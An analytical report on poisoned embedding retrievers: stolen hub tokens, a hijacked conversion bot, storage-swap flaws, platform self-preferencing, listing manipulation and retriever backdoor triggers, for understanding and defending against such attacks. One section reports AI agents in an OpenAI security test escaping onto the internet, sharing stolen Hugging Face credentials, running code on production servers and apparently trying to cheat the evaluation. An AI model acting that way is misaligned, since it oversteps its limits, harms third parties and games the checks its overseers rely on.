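A program that uploads models to Hugging Face identifies itself with an access token, a string that works like a password. Developers sometimes leave these tokens in code they publish. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports a search of GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 that found 1,681 valid tokens. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those gave write access to organisations' repositories. Lanyado, of the security company Lasso, obtained full access to the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, three well-known families of language models.

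Lanyado demonstrated the access by creating a new repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. The article shows no change to an existing model. It also reports write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, so a thief could also have tampered with data that other people train on.

A stolen token is more useful to an attacker than an abandoned name, because users are still loading the genuine model and an altered version would appear in its history as the publisher's own work. Users who load the model by name would receive the altered version at the next restart.

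The publishers could have prevented this by keeping tokens out of their code. Lanyado also asked Hugging Face to scan for exposed tokens and revoke them automatically, as GitHub does with GitHub tokens. Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware were among the organisations that revoked their exposed tokens on the day they heard about them. Using a fixed commit protects adopters here as it does against re-registered names, provided they don't choose the thief's version.

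### The conversion service

Hugging Face offered a service that converted pickle weight files to the safer safetensors format. Any user could request a conversion of any public model, and an official bot then sent the converted file to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept or reject. But the service had to load a pickle file to convert it, and loading a pickle file can run hidden code.

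HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed in 2024 that a malicious model could take over the service this way. An attacker could then have altered every model that passed through it, or used the bot's name to propose changes to any repository on the hub. Owners trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, including some accepted by Google and Microsoft. HiddenLayer found that, among each company's ten most-downloaded models, those with an accepted change from the bot had a combined 16.3 million downloads in the previous month.

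HiddenLayer didn't leak the bot's token and found no sign of compromise in the one Google model it discusses in detail, but it asked whether somebody had already hijacked the service unnoticed. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library, had already listed the weakness, arbitrary code execution in the conversion utility, in March 2023.

Hugging Face could have prevented the takeover by loading untrusted files on a machine that had no access to the bot's credentials. The service did check its output by comparing the sizes of the old and new files and rejecting a difference of more than 1%. That can catch a botched conversion but not altered weights, which take up as much space as the originals. A model's owner could have caught an altered file by comparing its weights with the originals before accepting it, though HiddenLayer points out that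 this takes a program, because nobody can read weights by eye. Many owners probably accepted the new file without comparing the weights because it came from an official bot and looked like a security improvement.

### The company's own store

Copying a model into private storage protects it from later changes on the hub if the copy arrives intact. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI, where companies keep and deploy their own models. The software placed each upload in a temporary storage area with a predictable name and didn't check who owned that area. An outsider who claimed the name first had about 2.5 seconds to swap the model before Google's system read it. In a test, Hadad swapped the model in time and ran code inside the infrastructure that served it.

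The flaw affected two versions of the software, and only customers who had left the storage setting at its default and did not yet have such a storage area in that region. Google completed its fix in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks exploiting the flaw. Victims could have detected the swap themselves by recording the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) before the upload and checking it again before deployment. This check would have exposed any replacement, even one that contained no malicious code and differed only in its weights.

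The last step is also vulnerable, because a setting in the running search system determines which embedding model it loads. HiddenLayer describes a flaw in ChromaDB, a vector database whose server acted on a user's embedding settings before checking whether the user had permission. An outsider could gain full control of the server process by putting a malicious model reference in those settings. The attacker could then change the search results directly and would hardly need a poisoned retriever.

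### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

AI agents in an OpenAI security test began to escape onto the public internet on 8 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Many adopters get their embedding models from Hugging Face, so it matters whether the agents could have altered, or did alter, the models there.

The agents could probably have altered some models on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access to the hub and shared the credentials with other agents. Write access would normally allow someone to change the models in those accounts, but the 14 users may not have published any embedding models that others rely on. The agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and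 gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, though this may not have let them reach the storage that holds the models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about the company's software packages and container images, which had been "verified clean". The disclosure came four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face may not have known about the 14 credentials yet, and a change made with one of them would look like the user's own.

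Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company found no unauthorised commit, package or container image that had shipped through its software supply chain, and no database write from the machines it examined. The article warns that "no unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean nobody had write access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes an agent using write access to source code to open a pull request and probe the system that builds the software. These findings are reassuring about the libraries that load models, but less so about the weights in users' repositories, which are not part of Hugging Face's own software.

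Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. OpenAI describes their work as an assessment of the agents' behaviour, which is different from checking the files on the hub.

These accounts don't show whether a hosted model changed. The agents probably didn't poison a retriever, since they had no obvious reason to. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. To be sure, someone would have to compare the models in the affected accounts with copies from before July.

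### A publisher who turns malicious

A publisher can release a sound model, gain users over a year or two and then poison it. The publisher might also sell the account, or hire someone who secretly poisons the model.

This case belongs with update tampering because, as with a stolen token, the first checkpoint was sound, the adopter's tests of it were valid, and the alteration came in an update. One could put it under the hub route on the grounds that the adopter trusted the wrong publisher from the start, but the adopter cannot know whether the publisher planned the change all along.

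Most of the protections against outsiders fail here because no one has stolen a credential or taken over a name, and the publisher can sign the altered file with its usual key. Pinning the model to a fixed commit still protects the adopter, but only until they upgrade. The adopter would then have to examine the new version as carefully as a model from an unknown publisher, and few people do that when a publisher has never caused them problems.

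Unlike someone considering an unknown model, the adopter can compare the update with a trusted earlier version. If the publisher claims only to have corrected the documentation, any change in the weights is suspicious. A malicious publisher would therefore claim to have trained the model further, and the adopter would then have to work out which of the changed rankings are improvements.

### Hosted embedding services

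Some adopters never have a checkpoint. They send text to a provider's server, which returns a vector, and the provider can change the model without telling anyone. These adopters can't pin a commit or hash the weights. They can only request a version by name and trust the provider to supply it.

Providers have a commercial reason to avoid careless changes, because their customers have stored vectors from the old model and a substantially different one would immediately spoil their search results. A sensible provider therefore gives a new model a new name and lets customers switch when they are ready. But it might not announce a small change, such as a lower-precision version that costs less to run, if it expects nobody to notice.

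An innocent change of this kind doesn't make the retriever poisoned, even if it damages some results, because nobody chose which queries to affect. If the provider, an employee or an intruder does choose them, a hosted service lets the attacker return altered vectors to one customer and normal ones to everybody else. A public file doesn't allow this, because everyone who downloads a given commit gets the same weights, which researchers anywhere can examine.

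Customers can still test for a change by keeping a fixed list of texts with their original vectors, sending the texts again from time to time and comparing the results. An unchanged model should return almost exactly the same vectors, with small differences from rounding and hardware. If the differences are larger, the customer knows that something has changed, but not what or why. An alteration that affects only a few queries could escape the test, because those queries are unlikely to be on the list.

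### When a change waits for re-indexing

A tampered update that moves the target query's vector affects the rankings at the next search, but one that moves the target passage's vector has no effect until someone encodes that passage again.

In a simple example, the query vector is at 0 degrees, an honest passage is at +20 and a target passage is at −25. The altered model moves only the target, to −19. This would raise the target's cosine score from 0.906 to 0.946, just above the honest passage's 0.940. But the index still holds the target's old vector at −25, so the honest passage stays in first place. The target overtakes it only after a re-index, perhaps months later, when people investigating a wrong answer may not think to check an old model update.

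This can happen even if the operator doesn't rebuild the whole index. Many systems encode documents when they arrive or when someone edits them, so a target passage that enters the corpus after the update gets its vector from the altered model, while older passages keep their existing vectors.

In the meantime, the operator can check whether the model has changed by encoding some stored passages again and comparing the results with the vectors in the index, which the old model produced. If the model is the same, the cosine between a passage's old and new vectors should be 1 to several decimal places. A rotation of five degrees gives 0.996, which would be a good match between two different texts but is a large discrepancy for the same text encoded twice. Even a smaller gap needs explaining if nobody was supposed to have changed the model.

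A small sample could miss a narrow alteration. Suppose the altered model noticeably changes the vectors of 100 passages out of a million and leaves the rest within rounding error. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain none of those 100 about 90% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. A real edit to the weights will probably shift many other vectors a little, which makes the sample more likely to reveal the alteration if those shifts are larger than the rounding error.

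Re-indexing destroys this evidence if the operator deletes the old vectors, because every remaining vector then comes from the altered model and is consistent with it. The best time to compare the old and new indexes is just before the deletion, when the operator can still run the same queries against both. But storage costs money, and an operator who considers the update routine has little reason to keep the old index for long.

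## A shopping platform that promotes its own items

A shopping platform already controls its retriever, so it can alter the rankings without a fake repository or a stolen token. The operator changes the embedding model so that its chosen products reach the top-k results, and its shopping assistant then recommends from that list. These products might carry the platform's own brand or come from a seller that pays a higher commission. The operator doesn't need to plant any documents, since the listings are already in its catalogue.

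Shoppers lose if they pay more or get a worse product than they would have with an honest ranking. Rival sellers lose sales when their goods fall out of the top-k, and they may never find out why. Ordinary security measures such as hashes, signatures and access controls help neither group, because they protect the operator by confirming that the running model is the one it approved, and here the operator approved the altered model. These measures help only if the operator is also a victim, for instance when a seller bribes an employee to alter the model in secret, which would be a case of update tampering.

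Liu and colleagues don't cite a real platform for their e-commerce scenario.

### One search for a blender

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a "quiet blender under 100 dollars". A typical system would use the price as a filter, and the retriever would rank the remaining blenders by how well their listings and reviews match the request. The platform may then re-rank them with a second formula, using factors such as ratings and delivery time, and may add advertisements. The language model follows the operator's instructions and writes a recommendation from whatever it receives.

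The operator can favour its own brand at any of these steps. In this example, four blenders pass the price filter and the language model receives the three with the highest scores. Independent sellers offer blenders A, B and C, which score 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79. The platform's own blender scores 0.77, so the model does not receive it.

| Where the favour enters | What the operator does | What the language model receives |
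|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing | A, B, C |
| Retriever weights | Alters the model so that the own-brand blender scores 0.81 | A, own brand, B |
| Re-ranking rule | Adds 0.04 to the score of every own-brand product | A, own brand, B |
| Paid placement | Adds the own-brand blender in an advertising slot | A, B, C, and the own brand marked as an advertisement |
| Instructions to the language model | Tells it to recommend the own brand first | A, B, C |

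The altered weights and the re-ranking rule produce the same list, and blender C loses its place either way. Only the altered weights make this a poisoned retriever, although the distinction would mean little to C's seller. The rule has the form

final score = s(q, d) + λ·b(d),

where s(q, d) is the retriever's score for the query and the product, b(d) is 1 for an own-brand product and 0 for any other, and λ is the size of the bonus, here 0.04. Anyone with access to the system can set λ to zero and see what the ranking would have been. Altered weights change s itself, which leaves no separate bonus to remove.

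The instruction fails in this example because the language model never receives the listing for the own-brand blender. If the retriever had ranked that blender third, the same instruction could have moved it to the top of the answer.

In a large catalogue, the retriever may only pick a few hundred candidates from millions of listings, and the re-ranking formula then sets the final order. If altered weights lift a product from 300th to 90th, it still needs a high score from that formula to reach first place. Altering the weights works better for excluding rivals, because re-ranking can't restore a blender that the retriever didn't pick.

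### What Amazon discloses about its assistant

Amazon launched a shopping assistant called Rufus in 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* is a first-hand account by the leader of the team that built it. Amazon trained a language model mainly on shopping data, including its whole catalogue, customer reviews, and community questions and answers. Before the assistant answers, it retrieves material from the same kinds of sources and calls "Stores APIs", which connect it to Amazon's own shopping services. It then queries internal systems to fill in parts of the answer. Amazon also trains the assistant using customers' ratings of its answers.

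In a later article, Amazon describes a router that chooses among several language models for each question, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and the custom model. The assistant takes a customer's past shopping into account in search results. It also handles price limits, as in Amazon's sample search "Men's jeans under $40", so the blender request is an ordinary one. According to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*, the renamed assistant looks very similar to Rufus, so the older description is probably still fairly accurate.

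Amazon doesn't explain in either account how the assistant ranks products or whether it uses an embedding model to select them. If the Stores APIs include Amazon's ordinary product search, any favouritism in that search would carry over to the assistant, and altering an embedding model might have little effect. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which of the four levers in the blender example Amazon could use, apart from advertising, which it openly sells.

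Amazon's shopping assistant reaches enough people for its rankings to matter. Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026) cites Amazon's figures of 300 million users in 2025 and nearly $12 billion a year in additional sales. Customers used to have to click an icon to open the assistant. The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push* reports that US customers now see AI answers by default for some searches, depending on the wording, while a search for "pants" still leads to the standard listings.

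### Why a platform might bother with the weights

A platform has easier ways to favour its own goods than altering its retriever. An engineer can change λ in minutes, apply it to exactly the products the company wants to promote, raise it before Christmas and remove it in January. Altering the retriever means checking that thousands of other searches still work, and perhaps encoding the catalogue again. Favouring the own brand by any method also means giving up a prominent position that the platform could have sold. Amazon's advertising sales reached $17.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 24% more than a year earlier, according to Modern Retail.

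A platform might still prefer the weights because they are harder to read. An investigator who obtains the ranking code can find a line that adds 0.04 to the scores of own-brand products. Competition cases have depended on rules of this sort. In the Supreme Court of Korea's *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), the competition regulator, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), had objected to a company's changes to its video search, including a "boosting" item in the relevance score used to order results. The court set aside the part of an earlier ruling that went against the company, sent that part back to the lower court and dismissed the KFTC's appeal. Investigators who can read a rule may therefore still fail to get a court to condemn it.

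If the preference is in the weights, the investigator has no such line to read and has to infer the preference from behaviour, which is harder. But someone still has to decide which products to favour, prepare the training examples and measure whether the change worked. This work leaves datasets, test results and messages, which a regulator with the power to demand documents can obtain.

An investigator with access to the retriever can also run a controlled test by changing only the brand name in a product listing and comparing the two scores across many queries. A consistent gain for the platform's brand would need an explanation, but it wouldn't prove favouritism, because an embedding model that nobody has tampered with may have learned associations with a well-known name. The investigator should therefore swap in other brands too, to see how much scores normally change.

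Outside auditors without such access have to work from the results shoppers see. Suppose the platform's own brand deserves a place in the top three in 30% of relevant searches and actually gets one in 36%. An auditor would need roughly 470 independent searches for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many searches is easy, but establishing that the right figure is 30% is much harder, because it requires judging how good the own-brand products are.

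A platform that favoured its own goods in a dozen obscure searches would probably go undetected in a sample of that size, but it would earn very little. Favouring them in the most popular searches would earn more, but an auditor would try those searches first. Profitable manipulation is therefore harder to hide for the platform than for a model-hub attacker who cares about one question at one company.

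Shopping assistants, however, are harder to audit than search pages. Each answer includes only a few products, and two customers may get different answers for legitimate reasons. For example, Amazon says Alexa for Shopping can use a customer's conversations with an Echo speaker. An auditor would have to use accounts with comparable histories and repeat each request several times.

A preference could also get into the weights without anybody editing them. Suppose a platform regularly trains its retriever on clicks. Products near the top get more clicks, so if the platform's own brand starts there, each new model may learn to rank it a little higher. Nobody chose that outcome, so it isn't poisoning. If the platform instead trains the retriever to favour products with a higher profit margin, the preference is deliberate, and an investigator could find it in the training objective, which is as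 readable as a ranking rule.

A platform's interests seem more likely to enter a retriever this way than through the targeted edits that Liu and colleagues study, because this way fits how companies already train ranking models. The regulatory cases and the academic study of ordinary search described next show that platforms have a motive to favour their own goods, but they don't establish that any platform has deliberately put such a preference into a retriever's weights.

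### How platforms have ranked their own goods

Coupang, South Korea's leading online retailer, sells its own brands alongside other companies' products. In June 2024, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) announced that Coupang had manipulated its search rankings. According to KBS World's *Coupang bị phạt hơn 100 triệu USD vì gian lận*, the regulator found that Coupang had used its algorithms since 2019 to put its own brands at the top of the "Coupang Ranking". Shoppers believed it reflected sales and average review scores. Sales of the products Coupang fixed at the top rose by 76%. The KFTC also found that Coupang had enlisted more than 2,000 employees to write favourable reviews of its own brands.

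The reviews and Coupang's general growth may also have contributed to the 76%, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a high position. But it suggests why a platform would want to control the top of the list. Fixing chosen products in the top positions sounds like an explicit rule, and it doesn't require changing a learned model.

The regulator first announced a fine of 140 billion won, about $100 million, and referred Coupang to prosecutors, according to Kwon, Seok and Yeom's *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands*. The fine under appeal is higher, at 162.8 billion won. Daum News' *Coupang appeals record $121 million fine for alleged search manipulation* reports that on 5 September 2024 Coupang's own-brand subsidiary asked the Seoul High Court to cancel the fine.

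The court was still hearing the appeal in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*, describes the central question as whether rankings should reflect the platform's business judgement or a product's objective quality. The argument for business judgement has some force, since a supermarket can legally put its own cereal at eye level. But shoppers don't treat shelf position as an objective ranking, and the KFTC's complaint is that they did treat the Coupang Ranking that way.

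Money Today's *"Excessive": Coupang Blocks Korea Fair Trade Commission Investigation with Cancellation Lawsuit* (2026) reported in August that Coupang had sued for the first time to cancel an on-site inspection by the regulator, while the earlier penalty cases were still in court. Even a regulator with legal powers may therefore have to defend its access to a platform's systems and records in court.

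Another Korean case is a reason not to treat the KFTC's findings as settled. In *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), the Supreme Court of Korea overturned a ruling against the operator of a price-comparison service and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court. The published judgment does not name the operator, but the service's history matches that of Naver, the country's largest search company. The operator also ran an online marketplace, so it had its own goods and sellers to favour.

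In the best-known European case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for showing its own comparison-shopping service in a prominent box at the top of the search page, while rival services appeared among the ordinary results, where Google's algorithms could demote them. The Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. Google argued that its shopping results improved its search and that the Commission was in effect ordering it to give competitors access to its facilities.

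The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024, but said that a dominant company doesn't automatically break competition law by favouring its own services. Whether it does depends on the circumstances of the market. Google's conduct again consisted of page layout and ranking algorithms that treated its own service and its rivals differently. Investigators could show this from the results, without having to find a preference inside a neural network.

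For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded the products each search returned, along with their positions and characteristics. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products received.

The study records what real customers see, which avoids one weakness of automated audits. But two blenders with the same price and star rating can still differ in how often customers return them, and the researchers don't have Amazon's data on returns. Amazon has maintained that it ranks products by what customers are likely to want, whoever sells them. The study makes this claim harder to believe but doesn't disprove it, and it can't show which part of the system produced the advantage.

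### What EU law requires of an assistant's retriever

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a designated platform from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from third parties. It also requires the platform to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, and the European Commission has designated Amazon's marketplace.

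The Act's definition of ranking covers the prominence of products in virtual assistants as well as in marketplaces, whatever technology the platform uses and even if the shopper sees only one result. An assistant inside Amazon's European marketplace would therefore probably fall under Article 6(5), whether the favouritism came from a retriever, a re-ranking rule or an instruction to the language model.

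This is an interpretation of the text, and it is less certain for an assistant that works outside the marketplace. For example, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026) reports that invited US customers could order from Amazon by text message in November 2026. If Amazon offered the same service in Europe, lawyers could argue over whether it was part of the marketplace or a separate product. The ban on favouring the platform's own goods also doesn't cover every commercial preference. If a platform favoured an independent seller that paid a higher commission, a complainant would have to rely on the requirement of fair conditions.

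The disclosure duties are broader but less demanding. EU consumer law requires marketplaces to tell shoppers the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance, and it bans undisclosed paid placement. The Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty for recommender systems, which include systems that order search results. A platform can meet these duties with a general description and needn't publish its code or weights. If own-brand status is one of the main parameters, the description should include it, but a shopper who reads only "relevance, price and ratings" can't check what went into "relevance".

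The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for annual independent audits, but these check compliance with that Act, which doesn't ban self-preferencing. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. With a record of past rankings, they could look for the kind of advantage that Farronato and colleagues measured. To find out whether the advantage comes from the retriever, they would also need to run the retriever on their own test queries and confirm that it is the version the platform actually uses.

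### Paid placement and disclosed preferences

Platforms already sell prominence openly. *Explaining Sponsored Products* (Rijo, 2026) describes Amazon's main ad format, in which an advertiser selects products, bids to show them against chosen keywords or other products, and pays when someone clicks. Amazon also offers ads in Alexa for Shopping, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in April 2026 that some products its assistant brings up will be organic and others sponsored.

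A retriever that favours the platform's own blender without telling shoppers is poisoned, even though the platform hasn't broken into any system. A labelled advertisement isn't poisoning, even if the product is a poor choice, because the shopper knows that somebody paid for the position and can give it less weight. Cases with some disclosure are harder to classify, such as when a platform mentions in a sentence of its terms of service that commercial considerations may affect the ranking.

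Disclosure should count only if it lets shoppers tell which products the platform moved and why. A "Sponsored" label next to a blender does that, but a sentence in the terms of service doesn't, because it applies equally to every product on the page. Telling sellers isn't enough either, since the shopper is the one relying on the recommendation. Every ranking reflects commercial choices, and this standard doesn't require a shop to label them all. Ranking a product higher for fast delivery may suit the platform, but shoppers generally want fast delivery too. Ranking a blender higher for its profit margin should be disclosed, because few shoppers would choose it for that reason.

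A preference in the weights is hard to label, even if the platform wants to be honest. The retriever produces a single score that combines relevance and favour, so the platform can't tell from the score which products appear because of the change. It would have to keep an unaltered copy of the model, run both models on each search and label the products that only the altered one lists. In the blender example, it would label the own-brand blender. A re-ranking rule makes this much easier, because the platform can calculate the ranking with λ set to zero.

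Advertising labels can also get lost between the retriever and the shopper. The language model may describe a product marked as an advertisement in the same tone as the others, and the shopper may not see the label unless the operator adds it to the answer separately. A text message has less room for such labels than a web page. Amazon hasn't said whether advertisements will appear in its replies to text orders, according to Rijo.

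Amazon's "sponsored prompts" favour a brand before the retriever runs. They are suggested questions on search and product pages, so a shopper looking at running shoes might see a question about one brand. Modern Retail reports that Amazon began introducing them in November 2025. Jassy said that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a brand's prompt continue the conversation about that brand. Once a shopper clicks, the question is about the brand, so an unaltered retriever will correctly return passages about it, and a test of the retriever would find nothing wrong. Whether the shopper was misled depends on how clearly Amazon labels the prompt as advertising.

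### What sellers can do with their own listings

A seller who wants the top position can't change the platform's retriever, only the text that it ranks. Unlike ordinary marketing that merely describes the product well, rewriting a listing to deceive the system is a form of corpus poisoning. Published experiments suggest that such rewriting works unreliably when a retriever must first select the text.

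Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tested this kind of attack on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with 365 users and 3,079 films. The attacker could see the recommendations but not the model, and could change only the films' tags. The aim was to promote unpopular films and demote popular ones. Adding one tag tailored to each film reduced a measure of the system's bias towards popular films from 0.938 to 0.919, or about 2%. Using the same pool of tags for every film instead increased the bias, raising the measure to 1.394. Unpopular films were harder to move than popular ones, which suggests that an obscure seller may struggle to promote its items this way. The attacker could also edit films throughout the catalogue, whereas a real seller controls only a few listings.

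In a second study, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite up to about 10% of a film's description. They tested three kinds of rewriting on two versions of the recommender, one using an OpenAI model and the other a Sentence Transformers encoder, and measured the films' average rank at three points. With the OpenAI model, the unpopular films moved up in eight of nine comparisons. At the retrieval stage, for example, the strongest rewriting improved their average rank from 31.5 to 25.2. With the Sentence Transformers encoder, they moved up in only one of nine, and the same rewriting worsened their average rank from 21.0 to 32.2.

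Nazary and colleagues' results don't support their further conclusion that the edits can demote popular films. The films' average rank got worse in only 2 of 18 comparisons, by 0.15 and 0.04 places, and improved in the other 16. Several averages in the final recommendations are simple fractions such as 7.50 and 6.67, which suggests they come from a handful of films. The safest reading is that a listing written to rank well with one embedding model may have no effect, or backfire, with another. A seller usually doesn't know which model the platform uses.

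Edits work better once the page is already in the language model's input. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) asked two Claude models for ranked recommendations and altered one of the web pages supplied to them to try to move a chosen business to first place. An automated system could revise the page up to 20 times in each trial. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful versions worked again about 80% of the time in fresh sessions. Ready-made lists and plain claims about a business's rank generally worked better than direct instructions to the model.

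A success rate of one half is high for someone who controls a single page. But Caville and colleagues kept the set of pages and their order fixed, so the altered page never had to compete for a place in the top-k. They didn't measure how often it would reach the model through a live search, and they didn't test a shopping platform. On such a platform, an assistant may never retrieve a persuasive listing from a seller ranked ninetieth.

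Sellers willing to break the platform's rules can also create fake customers. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used fake accounts to promote items in recommenders that learn from users' behaviour. The fake accounts equalled 0.05% of the user base, or 500 accounts on a platform with a million users. In a test with Amazon book data, the promoted item appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 0.38% of the real users measured, compared with none for the closest earlier method. That is a small gain, and Mao and colleagues don't claim that the accounts would get past a platform's fraud detection. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) reports a stronger attack that combines fake users with triggers in item titles, but it needs to corrupt 1% of the training data.

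All of these methods leave traces in listings or account records. The platform has good reason to look for them, because manipulation by sellers worsens its results and hurts its advertising business. Competition between sellers also limits the gains. Caville and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which one content provider's advantage could disappear when several providers optimised their pages at once. A platform that changes its own retriever doesn't lose its advantage this way, because no seller can make the same change.

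## What each route lets the attacker do and know

A stranger who uploads an altered model to a hub controls its weights, as does a shopping platform that alters its own retriever. But the platform can also read every listing in its catalogue and every search its customers make. The stranger doesn't know who will install the model, which documents it will search or what anyone will ask, so an attack that is easy for the platform may be impossible for the stranger.

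### Six questions about the attacker

Six questions capture most of these differences. The answers, together with the attacker's aim, make up the attack setting.

1. Can the attacker change the weights? Someone who can only add training data influences the weights but doesn't choose them.
2. Can the attacker add documents to the corpus? This includes indirect means, such as publishing a web page that the operator's software later collects.
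3. Can the attacker see the corpus? A copy of the same public documents serves nearly as well as access to the operator's own.
4. Can the attacker predict the queries? Knowing the exact wording allows more than knowing the general subject.
5. Can the attacker query or change the language model? Asking it questions is a way to test whether the attack works.
6. Can the attacker alter the retriever again later? If so, they can correct mistakes and choose new targets.

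| | Stranger on a model hub | Intruder in the update pipeline | Shopping platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights? | Yes, before uploading the model | Usually, but only indirectly if they just supply training data | Yes, it owns the model |
| Add documents? | Usually not, unless the adopter indexes pages that outsiders can write | Only if their access extends to the adopter's document store | Yes, but it has no need to, since its products are already listed |
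| See the corpus? | Only if it is public and the attacker guesses which one the adopter uses | Possibly from inside the adopter's network, not from a publisher's account | Yes, it is the platform's own catalogue |
| Predict the queries? | Roughly, from the variant's language or subject | Precisely if they can read the search logs, otherwise roughly | Yes, from its search logs |
| Query or change the language model? | Can query it if the service is public and they can identify it | Can often query it, and can change it only with wider access | Both, within its supplier's limits if it rents the model |
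| Alter the retriever later? | Can upload a new version, which the adopter must then install | Yes, while the access lasts | Yes, at any time |

The middle column has the most conditions because the update pipeline runs through several organisations. An attacker who steals a publisher's access token can change the weights that thousands of adopters load, but can't see their documents or searches. An intruder in one company's model store can affect only that company, but may find its corpus, search logs and language-model instructions on the same network.

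An intruder with that much access could edit the documents or instructions directly, but might prefer to alter the retriever if the company's staff read both and never test its rankings.

### Exact questions or a trigger

An attacker who knows exactly what someone will ask can alter the retriever for that question alone. Dai and colleagues do this in DisarmRAG, and Liu and colleagues do it with CAREAttack, which they test on batches of 100 questions.

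A change this narrow is easier to hide, but it can easily miss the intended user. Dai and colleagues design their alteration to leave similar questions unaffected, so a customer who words the question differently may get the normal results. The attacker could target more wordings, but changes made for different questions can interfere with one another, and both groups had to develop ways to reconcile them. The attacker can predict the exact wording most easily where software supplies it, such as on a support page with buttons for ready-made questions.

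If the attacker can't predict whole questions, they can use a trigger. The altered behaviour then applies to any query that contains it, including questions the attacker never thought of. A trigger reaches more users, but it also reaches more of the people who test the model. If a share p of ordinary queries contains the trigger, the chance that a random test of m queries includes at least one of them is

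1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

The chance that a set of 500 test queries includes the trigger is about 39% if the trigger appears in one query per thousand, and over 99% if it appears in one per hundred. The tester could still miss it, because a trigger in 1% of queries lowers the average score by at most one percentage point. On a service that receives 10,000 queries a day, that trigger would also affect about 100 users daily, while a change that targets one particular question might affect two.

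### Who supplies the trigger

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues test "author", "how" and the string "##" as triggers. Almost nobody would type "##" in an ordinary question, so an accuracy test is unlikely to include it. But the attacker has to get it into the query, which they could do with a link that opens the assistant with a question already filled in.

Attackers usually gain nothing by typing the trigger themselves, because they would only spoil their own answer. The exception is an attack that makes a search agent (a language model that decides when to search again) search longer than it needs to. Xu and colleagues include this among their attacks. The operator pays for the extra searches, so the attacker gains even if no other user types the trigger.

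When the trigger is a common word, ordinary users supply it without knowing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) give "file" as an example in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. Their method, VenomRACG, attacks systems that retrieve code samples for a language model to imitate, and programmers often ask about files. It pairs the common word in the query with a marker in the planted code. Li and colleagues call the marker the trigger and the query word the target, but here "trigger" means the query word. "How" would be a poor choice for a secret attack on a question-answering system because almost any test would include it.

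Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) use grammatical errors as the trigger in *Whispers in Grammars*, so only some users activate the attack. They include 27 types of error, such as a missing article or the wrong verb form, modelled on a collection of essays by learners of English. People writing in a second language would probably activate the attack more often than others, and testers might miss it if their test questions are carefully written. Long and colleagues warn that a very frequent trigger would give the attack away, and they chose grammatical errors because these are common but easy to overlook.

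A trigger can also be a topic. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Clop and Teglia in which the retriever returns the same planted document for any query about a chosen topic, however the user words it.

A topic trigger should also work better than the others in systems that rewrite questions before searching. Rewriting might correct the grammar, drop "##" or replace "author" with "writer", but it has to keep the subject. In the agent system that Xu and colleagues attack, the retriever receives the user's original question with each new query from the agent, so every search includes any trigger word in the question. If another system passed on only the agent's query, the trigger word could be lost.

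### What corpus access changes

An attacker who can't add documents can promote an unhelpful passage already in the corpus or push useful ones out of the top-k, but can't introduce a false statement that no document contains. DisarmRAG is unlikely to work in this setting because it needs a passage telling the language model not to check its sources, which an ordinary corpus probably doesn't contain.

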